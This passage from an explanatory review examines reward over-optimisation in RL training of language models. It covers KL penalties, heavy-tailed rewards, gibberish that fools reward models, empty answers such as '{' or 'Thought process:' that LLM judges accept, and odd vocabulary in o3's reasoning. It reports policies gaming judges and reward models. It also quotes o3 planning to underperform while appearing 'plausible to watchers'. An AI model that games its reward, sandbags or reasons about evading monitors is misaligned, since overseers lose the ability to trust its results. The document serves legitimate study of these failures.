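so retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from one stage to the next and that distances add up, and it must fail once the stages become very short. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier found that new comparisons helped with summaries but made no difference to the simpler task of writing in a given style.

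### Why equal KL does not mean equal exploitation

Under RL, the gold score peaked and then declined at much larger KL divergences from the starting policy than under best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human raters. When best-of-n and RL policies had the same average reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, but the RL policies were further from the starting policy.

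KL counts every change to the distribution, whether or not it affects the score. Best-of-400 has a KL of about 5 nats, all of which comes from favouring outputs that the proxy ranks highly. A policy that opens every answer with a phrase the starting policy uses once in 148 answers, but is otherwise unchanged, has also moved about 5 nats. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward model's score, this policy exploits the proxy's errors no more than before. RL produces both kinds of change, because an update that reinforces a high-scoring answer raises the probability of all its tokens, including those that didn't affect the score.

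The proxy score is a better measure for comparing methods. RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Early on, RL needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that policies reached at a given KL but did not improve their gold score at that KL, so the extra reward came from the proxy's errors. The optimum of the penalised objective is the policy with the highest proxy reward for its KL, regardless of its gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings, and they ran all their other RL experiments without one.

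### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can also exploit a reward model heavily at a KL close to zero if the reward is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

If the share of the starting policy's outputs with a reward above t is t⁻³, one output in 10¹² has a reward above 10,000. A policy that raises the combined probability of those outputs to one in 1,000, and scales down the rest, increases the mean reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million and a combined probability of one in 100,000, the mean still rises by more than 10, and the KL is about 0.0003 nats. If the share above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, raising the mean by 10 requires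 a KL of about 10 nats at either threshold.

Kwa and colleagues show that this construction works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy can't have much higher average quality, so nearly all the added reward is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A developer watching the KL would see almost no change, even though the policy now produces, once in every 1,000 outputs, something the starting policy produced once in 10¹².

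Kwa and colleagues' result for light tails is more encouraging but needs a stronger assumption. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The result for heavy tails does not need independence, but it proves only that bad policies with a low KL exist, not that RL finds them. They think it more likely that ordinary penalised training would raise both reward and KL. A reward with a modest upper limit removes the problem.

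One study tested whether real rewards have heavy tails using two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. It scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little evidence about outputs rarer than about one in 10,000, so the study also used an optimiser to search for token strings that Starling scored highly.

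The best string the search found was around 133 tokens long and had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama, or −10 nats per token. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Selecting good outputs from ordinary samples would raise reward far more for the same KL. On this evidence, the strings that Starling overrated were far too improbable for the small reward they earned, but a better search might find others.

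If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, and that whatever makes a text score too highly also tends to make it worse. The Reddit summaries fit this explanation, because the appeals for help that may have raised their scores also made them worse.

### Newer reward models

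The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes. But many of the recent examples are fluent and consist of things the starting policy already wrote. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of over-optimised replies that are too cautious or too wordy, including a rambling answer about Christmas traditions, but none would look out of place among an assistant's normal output.

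*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports how often a chat model said "bye" before and after training. The training reward came partly from a model that predicted whether users would give a message a "love" reaction. Users often give that reaction at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of the chat model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate optimisation and to 2.8% with aggressive optimisation. In some conversations, the aggressively optimised model said goodbye on every turn. The overall increase is about 3.9-fold, which best-of-4 sampling could achieve.

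Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain word sequences among the patterns that policies exploit to score highly. A fixed reward model can't adjust as these patterns become more common. Huang and colleagues propose updating its final scoring layers throughout training and giving it the policy's internal activations as an extra input. In their tests, this raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 6.3% with little extra computation.

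Other researchers have deliberately used RL to look for a reward model's errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to find poor responses that scored highly and were unlike the reward model's training data. The policy found them even for Nemotron 340B, a very large reward model. Adding such responses to the reward model's training data made later RL more stable.

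The most extreme results come from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). One of its targets was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. An RL search found meaningless strings that scored about 44 on average, whereas GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged about 17. Random tokens averaged about −3, so the reward model gave high scores to particular patterns that the search had to find, not to all unfamiliar text.

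Ordinary RL would be much less likely to produce such gibberish. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty, and they scored a transformed version of their policy's output, which let the search reach strings that a language model would hardly ever produce directly. A KL penalty would also reduce the net reward for these strings. Suppose a policy always wrote one of them, gained 26.3 points over a good answer, and lost 0.05 points per nat of divergence. The penalty would cancel the gain at about 530 nats. At 10 nats per token, as for the string that Starling wrongly scored highly, the penalty would exceed the gain for gibberish longer than about 53 tokens.

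## Empty answers accepted by a language-model judge

In RL with checkable answers, a second language model often acts as the judge. It compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and outputs yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Many judges output yes for a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", even though having a reference answer should make cheating hard. In one published run, the policy ended up producing almost nothing but such empty answers.

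Developers use such judges because programs that compare answers by fixed rules reject too many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of the correct ones, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers as the models writing them got stronger.

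### What the judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten strings as complete answers to questions from five test sets. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were phrases that usually open a solution. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" for 67% to 91% of the questions, depending on the test set. Its acceptance rate over all ten strings was 67%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 13% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

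Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bigger Qwen model does worse because it solves the question itself and then compares the reference with its own solution, ignoring the answer it should be grading. When they deleted the question from the prompt, its acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. The prompt may also explain why the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted only about 1% of the bogus answers used by Huang and colleagues. They left the question out for judges they had not trained, and told the judge to reject nonsense. A judge's false-positive rate therefore depends on its prompt.

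Whether a judge accepts an empty answer also depends on the exact string. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 8% of answers made of stray symbols. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that the same model accepted "{" alone 69% of the time. One transcript from Huang and colleagues suggests how a brace can pass. The reference answer was 0.3, and a different judge read "{" as the set {0.3}, then reasoned that a set with one member is equivalent to that member.

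Newer judges are generally better at rejecting empty answers, but the improvement is uneven. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and "Thought process:" on only 3%, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%. Using a panel of judges gives limited help because their errors overlap. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

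A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy writes the string that triggers it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) points out that the usual automated attacks produce strings with a perplexity of a million or more, or at least 13.8 nats per token, which a policy would never sample. It instead searched the judges' own next-token predictions and found short, plausible strings that passed the judge more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 pairings of judge and test set.

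### Two training runs that went wrong

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and sampled four answers to each of 30,000 questions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". Nearly all the rest were other openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of all these answers correct.

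The paper gives no count of such answers before training, so the size of the change is unknown. The run's KL penalty was very weak, initially 0.01 per nat. At that rate, the penalty for giving a one-in-a-million answer every time would be only 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer (before the run normalised rewards).

Huang and colleagues also started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and no KL penalty. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the judge saw only what the program had rejected. To improve their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of good grading. It then recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right. But it also became easier to fool:

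| Bogus answer | Accepted before fine-tuning the judge | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority ("As an AI assistant, I know…") | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Stray symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average of 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards matched those GPT-4o would have given, but then they surged, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long strings of random characters. The judge accepted many different random strings, so the policy did not have to find a particular one. The same divergence appeared after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 on a science dataset. It did not appear with the original, untrained judge or with xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues do not report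 how often the policy gave either kind of answer before training.

They needed GPT-4o as a referee because the rewards alone could not show that anything was wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more generally that if a fixed verifier's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. The theorem excludes outside knowledge, though, and a person who read a few outputs would notice the braces at once.

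### Exposure

The untrained DeepSeek judge was easy to fool too, and yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies were not strong enough to do so. Lyu and colleagues start from a simpler idea, that training can reinforce a bogus answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such events per training step the pattern's exposure:

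exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per step, p is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

In one run, the policy generated 256 responses per step and the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The starting policy claimed in 2.13% of its responses to have confirmed the answer with "advanced algorithms", and the judge accepted that claim 61% of the time. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The starting policy also wrote "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" in 0.59% of responses, without listing any theorems. The judge accepted this 90% of the time, but the exposure was 1.4 because the line was rarer. The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" line first, from step 60, although an audit of the judge alone would have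 flagged the missing theorems as the bigger danger.

Lyu and colleagues had to create those starting rates. Their original policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They sampled eight responses from it for each of 21,845 problems, and only 19 of the 174,760 responses, about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 known patterns. Exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every such response. When they trained this policy against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the patterns appeared 5 times in 76,800 samples and the policy never exploited the judge.

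They therefore seeded the patterns before RL by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some answers replaced by bogus strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that how often the policy wrote a pattern did not depend on how readily judges accepted it. They then measured every pattern's exposure and recorded their predictions before RL began.

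### Which pattern wins

The 36 main runs, including three unseeded controls, used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, all seeded. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the most frequent in only 2.

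In these runs, no policy learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. The exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, and the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The 1.92 figure probably depends on the length of the runs. At that rate, a pattern receives 576 rewards over 300 steps, well within the range needed, so a policy might learn to exploit a rarer pattern in a longer run.

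One objection is that bogus strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would include by accident. Lyu and colleagues responded with six more runs that seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted that the policy would exploit one pattern, while either the false-positive rate or how often the policy itself produced each pattern predicted the other. Exposure predicted the exploited pattern correctly in all six runs. In four further runs they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted correctly in three. Blocking a pattern that the policy had previously exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

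All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No run on easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, was exploited, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. GRPO's scoring explains much of this difference. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so an accepted response gets a weight of 2.5 if the judge accepts only one in a group of eight, but 0.54 if it accepts six.

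A pattern must also beat the competition. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, a pattern's average weight is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is negative whenever the judge accepts the pattern less often than the other responses. Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, so a "{" that passes 63% of the time gained almost nothing there. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23%, and the same "{" gained a lot. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for part of the difference.

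The same formula explains why the first pattern to take hold is sometimes replaced later. In two runs judged by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "{" took hold first, at step 40. As it filled the groups, q rose towards its own acceptance rate of 69%, so only patterns the judge accepted more often could still gain. "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, took hold 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both. This can happen only if the policy is still sampling the second pattern. In the run with the "advanced algorithms" line, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared, so the first one remained. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts which exploit takes hold first, but not which one is there at the end. Zhao and colleagues list only the final outputs of their collapsed run, so "Thought Process:" may have replaced an earlier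 pattern.

### Why earlier runs collapsed without seeding

Neither earlier group had planted anything, and both of their policies found an exploit.

| Run | Starting policy | Responses drawn | Patterns before RL | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | about 120,000 | not reported | yes |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned judge | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | about 3.7 million by step 450 | not reported | yes |
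| Lyu and colleagues, unseeded, same judge as Huang's | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 76,800 | 1 in 9,200 | no |
| Lyu and colleagues, seeded, hard problems | the same, fine-tuned on seeded data | 76,800 per run | up to about 4% per pattern | 12 of 21 runs |

The judge can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues' unseeded run used the same judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had exploited. But the judge does matter when the policy stays the same. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while its untrained original accepted it on only 13%. With identical seeded policies on hard problems, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation of the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and of the original in one. This difference between the judges explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle about the untrained judge better than a weak policy does.

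Scale could explain much of the gap with Huang and colleagues. They drew 8,192 responses per step, so by step 450 they had drawn 48 times as many as a whole run by Lyu and colleagues. If their policy had also written bogus answers once in 9,200 responses, it would have produced about 400 of them by then. At a 63% acceptance rate, that is about 250 rewards, just inside the range of 234 to 804. This estimate is generous because it combines all the patterns and gives them one of the judge's higher acceptance rates. GRPO also averages over each batch, so one accepted brace among thousands of responses moves the policy less than one among 256. Nobody has tested whether the total number of rewards, their share of a batch, or the number of groups that contain one determines the onset.

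The size of Zhao and colleagues' training run doesn't explain its collapse. At a rate of one in 9,200 responses, the entire run would have contained about 13 bogus answers. To collect even 234 rewards at a 90% acceptance rate, the policy would have had to write a bogus answer about every 460 responses, averaged over the run. So either the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote bare openers far more often than the instruction-tuned model did, or far fewer rewards were enough to cause the collapse in their training set-up.

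The first explanation is plausible but untested. "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a solution, so the policy would only have to stop there, and instruction tuning teaches a model to finish its answers.

Whether a policy learns to exploit the judge also depends on chance and the choice of starting model. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained four models on four mixes of rewards, with GPT-4o judging the factual answers against references, and saw exploitation in one of the 16 runs. After about 400 steps, a Qwen3-4B policy began adding headers, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections to wrong answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31% of its answers to one set of questions correct, although only 7% contained the reference answer. This exploit was not rare to begin with. Headers appeared in 59% of the policy's responses on its training task, but also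 in up to 22% of responses from the other runs. The larger Qwen3-8B never exploited the same judge on the same data.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained two models on hard medical questions using the same weak judge. Qwen3-8B improved on its starting score, while Qwen3-1.7B fell well below its own. They did not establish why the results differed.

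Counting bare openers would settle the question about Zhao and colleagues' starting policy. In 10,000 responses from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to their training questions, there would be about 22 bare openers at a rate of one in 460 and about one at a rate of one in 9,200.

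## Odd vocabulary in OpenAI's reasoning models and ChatGPT

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't favour ordinary wording in the chain of thought, just as Facebook's negotiating agents earned nothing extra for good English. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, came to use familiar words with unfamiliar meanings during RL, and parts of the finished model's reasoning were strings of unrelated words. ChatGPT later began mentioning goblins more often in its visible answers, a milder oddity, and in that case OpenAI identified the reward that caused it.

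### Ordinary words with new meanings

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3's reasoning at several points during its RL on capability tasks, before any safety training. Metagaming is their name for reasoning about how something outside a scenario might score or monitor the model. In one test, the instructions told the model not to use code, and it reasoned about whether anyone would see that it had used code.

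Across five test scenarios, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this training. Later they became more frequent, and more of their uses referred to graders or monitors outside the scenario. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) quotes o3 planning to do badly on a task but to "appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests".

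Counting only how often the word appears would understate this change. Suppose "watchers" became ten times as frequent, and the share of its uses referring to a grader rose from 10% to 80%. The word's log frequency would rise by 2.3 nats, but its use to mean a grader would become 80 times as common, a rise of 4.4 nats.

Part of the rise probably comes from o3 writing about oversight more often, which would increase its use of every word for overseers. Over the same training, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, and explicit reasoning about "reward" increased too. Longer reasoning is not the cause, at least in a scenario about falsifying logs, where metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Isolating the change in vocabulary would require counting how many of the passages that mention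 a grader use the word "watchers" for it.

"Redwood" is a similar case. In the five scenarios, o3 mentioned Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more often than OpenAI, usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research as the source of an evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so this may not be a mistake about the source. The association may well come from pretraining, since Redwood has published a good deal about such tests.

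This evidence doesn't show how rare these uses were in the pretrained model, because the later checkpoints are compared only with the earliest one, which had already been through some RL. "Watchers" is also an ordinary word for people who watch. Once a passage is about someone checking the model's work, a base model might give the word a probability of one in a thousand at the right point, or 6.9 nats of improbability, which is common for a single word.

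### Strings of "disclaim" and "illusions"

The finished o3 also wrote passages such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", sometimes repeating one word ten times or more. OpenAI's researchers found these words by comparing how often they appeared in o3's reasoning and in general web text. That comparison didn't help much with "watchers", which they spotted only through long manual reading.

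According to figures that 1a3orn cites, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on science questions as in human text, a difference of 9.0 nats. If the word makes up one in a million words of web text, it made up about one in 120 words of that reasoning.

Web text is a poor substitute for the base model, though. It includes recipes, so a base model working on a chemistry question would probably write "marinade" even less often than the web average. But the count also includes every repetition in a loop, and only the first few odd words of a loop have to be improbable under the base model.

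Schoen has since attributed the increase in these strings largely to OpenAI's later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. In the transcripts from before that stage, single odd words such as "Redwood" and a misplaced "Myself" were already common, but the long repetitions were much rarer. Only a few of those transcripts are public, so outsiders can't check the size of the difference. If Schoen is right, the most bizarre text associated with o3 is weak evidence of what RL on correct answers does by itself.

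1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, which can operate together, and suggests evidence that would tell them apart:

| Possible cause | How the odd words would arise | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | They help the model solve the task | Deleting them greatly reduces accuracy |
| By-products ("spandrels") | They happened to occur in successful attempts | Deleting them changes little |
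| Context refresh | Filler breaks up a repetitive line of reasoning | They come in long blocks, and deleting them does some harm |
| Deliberate obfuscation | They hide the reasoning from readers | More of them when someone may be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the wording in place | Penalising them costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere | More of them on unusual questions, with no large rise over training |

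The figures for "marinade" count against obfuscation. On alignment tests, the word was 6,943 times as frequent as in human text, a lower ratio than on the science questions, even though the model had more reason to expect a reader on the alignment tests.

Deleting the odd words could help separate the first two causes, but the result is hard to interpret. Sullivan and Koller report that in 2025 Arun Jose removed illegible passages from the reasoning of several models, and accuracy fell considerably. This suggests that the passages helped the models answer correctly. But the models had never been trained on reasoning with gaps, so accuracy might have fallen even if the missing words had no function.

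### Reasoning in two languages

Language mixing is easier to measure than a change of meaning because a program can count it. It is also the only case here with published rates for a pretrained model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without using supervised examples first. The reward checked only whether the answer was right and whether the output followed a simple format (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Guo and colleagues connect the language mixing with the base model's training data, which was mainly in those two languages.

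The run had a KL penalty, but it could hardly have kept the reasoning close to the base model. Its coefficient was 0.001, so 100 nats of divergence subtracted only 0.1 from a reward of about 1 for a correct answer. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty no longer applied to earlier drift.

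For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models at different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems, each in a Chinese and an English version. They ignored formulas and counted the problems on which a model switched between the two languages:

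| Model | Last main stage of training | Mixing, Chinese prompts | Mixing, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RL on human preferences | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later version | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RL on human preferences | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.0% |
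| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The largest increase in language mixing over a pretrained model was from 14.8% to 77.4% of Chinese problems, a factor of 5.2, or about 1.7 nats. The base model mixed languages on none of the 500 English problems, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, the rate of QwQ-32B-Preview. In these figures, RL amplifies something the base model already did regularly.

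R1-Zero's low rate is surprising, given what its developers reported. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may explain it, because they always took the model's most likely next token. A switch with a 10% chance at each of twenty places in a solution would never have appeared in their test, but ordinary sampling would produce at least one such switch 88% of the time. R1-Zero also has no usable baseline. DeepSeek-V3-Base mixed languages on 32.2% of the Chinese problems, but they set it aside because it tended to ramble about irrelevant things without stopping.

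Some of the language mixing seems to have earned reward. When Li and colleagues blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also found that mixing increased over successive checkpoints of a smaller model trained with GRPO. Among attempts at the same problem, the mixed ones tended to score higher, so GRPO reinforced them. Switching might help when the English word is shorter and less ambiguous. For example, "undefined" is one token and unambiguous, whereas either of the usual Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and has a second meaning.

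But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, blocking English raised accuracy. In a larger comparison of more than 80,000 chains of thought, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that accurate switching correlated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. These are only correlations, and difficult problems may cause both the dense switching and the errors. RL could therefore reinforce a general tendency to switch that raises accuracy on some problems and lowers it on others.

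Foreign words also appeared in the reasoning of a more recent OpenAI model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. According to Apollo, the words often made sense in their English sentences and were more common where the reasoning had deteriorated into loops.

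GPT-5.3-Codex produces these tokens 34 times as often as GPT-5, a difference of 3.5 nats per token. The share of chains of thought that contain any of them depends on how they are spread. If they occurred independently, a 1,000-token chain would have a 15% chance of containing at least one at GPT-5's rate and a more than 99% chance at GPT-5.3-Codex's. If they cluster in loops, far fewer chains would contain any. Because GPT-5 is also heavily trained, the comparison does not show what either model's pretrained version would have written.

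### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether RL on outcomes normally produces vocabulary like o3's. Schoen argues that reasoning drifts in meaning unless something prevents it. On this view, models that reason in plain English do so because their developers trained the reasoning itself, on purpose or by accident, or fine-tuned them on readable reasoning from an earlier model. The changes in o3 before safety training are the best evidence for this view. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay quotes a passage in which Meta's developers describe something similar in a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in RL, but it could increase later if some successful attempts contained it.

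Others regard o3 as an outlier and attribute its wording to its particular training set-up. Most models from other developers reason in something close to ordinary English, including models more capable than o3 and some that probably received more RL, so high performance doesn't require strange wording. GPT-5 shares several of o3's characteristic words, but it may have inherited them through shared training or data, in which case it is not an independent example. 1a3orn also points out that English already has plenty of words for fine distinctions, so a model would gain little from a private code.

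People on this side think much of the clipped style in other models comes from human notes. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg" in its reasoning, although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A length penalty would not favour that abbreviation, but a model that had learned from people's shorthand might well use it.

The default-drift view has trouble explaining why some models' reasoning is readable. It has to assume that their developers put some pressure on the reasoning to keep it readable, which outsiders usually can't verify. If every readable model is treated as a sign of hidden pressure, no model could count against the view. The intervention that outsiders know most about, o3's safety training, apparently made its reasoning less readable. R1-Zero is a better test because its developers used neither supervised examples nor a language reward. Its reasoning did drift,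 but people who have read both models' reasoning find R1-Zero's much easier to follow than o3's.

The view that o3 is an outlier does not explain well why words changed meaning in o3 while RL rewarded only capability tasks. Attributing the change to "a particular training set-up" explains little until someone identifies the part responsible. The view also needs a second explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose foreign words are not the ones o3 was known for. The illegible passages Jose reported, some from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, would make o3 less exceptional, but critics suspect that badly configured servers produced some of that text. Jose says the illegibility remained after he excluded providers that ran compressed versions of the models.

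Sullivan and Koller offer a possible middle position, that drift appears when a task requires behaviour the base model lacks. Of their three small models, only Qwen showed no extra drift under RL. The pretrained Qwen model already reached the right answer to 61% of the school mathematics problems, but it often lost credit by going on to invent further questions. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. The Llama and Gemma models began at 8% and 3%, so they had much more to learn, and their outputs became harder to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but the three models come from different families and differ in many other ways, and the experiment used only one set of problems. The hypothesis also implies that every model trained at the limit of its abilities should drift, so it does not explain why so many of the strongest models remain readable.

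The most important missing evidence is how often the pretrained models behind these systems produce the same usages. For o3, OpenAI could give its base model the opening of a chain of thought, sample many continuations, and count how many call a grader "watchers". It could also compute the base model's probability for each odd word at the point where it first appears in a chain of thought, leaving out later repetitions because they are easier to predict. A probability of one in a hundred for "watchers" would mean that RL had reinforced an available synonym, while one in a billion would mean that RL had built up a usage the base model almost never produced.

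Even that second result would be explicable, because RL on long reasoning samples an enormous number of tokens. R1-Zero's training drew about 5.3 million outputs. If these averaged 1,000 tokens each, a word that the policy used once in 100 million tokens would still have appeared about 53 times. RL reinforces every token in a correct answer, whether or not it was useful. It can therefore find a single odd word much more easily than an odd 200-token passage, which requires many unlikely choices to occur together.

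A second useful experiment would run the same RL from two starting policies, one fine-tuned on tidy reasoning and one not, without rewarding wording in either run. If drift is the default, the reasoning from both should eventually become hard to read, whereas if the starting point matters most, this should happen only to the policy that wasn't fine-tuned on tidy reasoning.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

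Nobody has identified the reward responsible for "watchers", but OpenAI found the one behind a much simpler habit. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors.

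A 175% rise means "goblin" became 2.75 times as frequent, a change of ln 2.75, or about 1.0 nat. The change for "gremlin" is 0.4 nats. Choosing whichever of three answers from the earlier model mentioned goblins most would have been enough to produce the larger increase. ChatGPT already mentioned goblins occasionally before the launch, so the increase isn't evidence that the word's starting probability was vanishingly small. The earlier model had also been through RL, so the figure doesn't compare an RL-trained model with a pretrained one.

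A change this small is easy to miss in training. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence would be about 0.0001 nats. OpenAI says the habit crept in without the failed test or jump in a training metric that usually reveals a bug.

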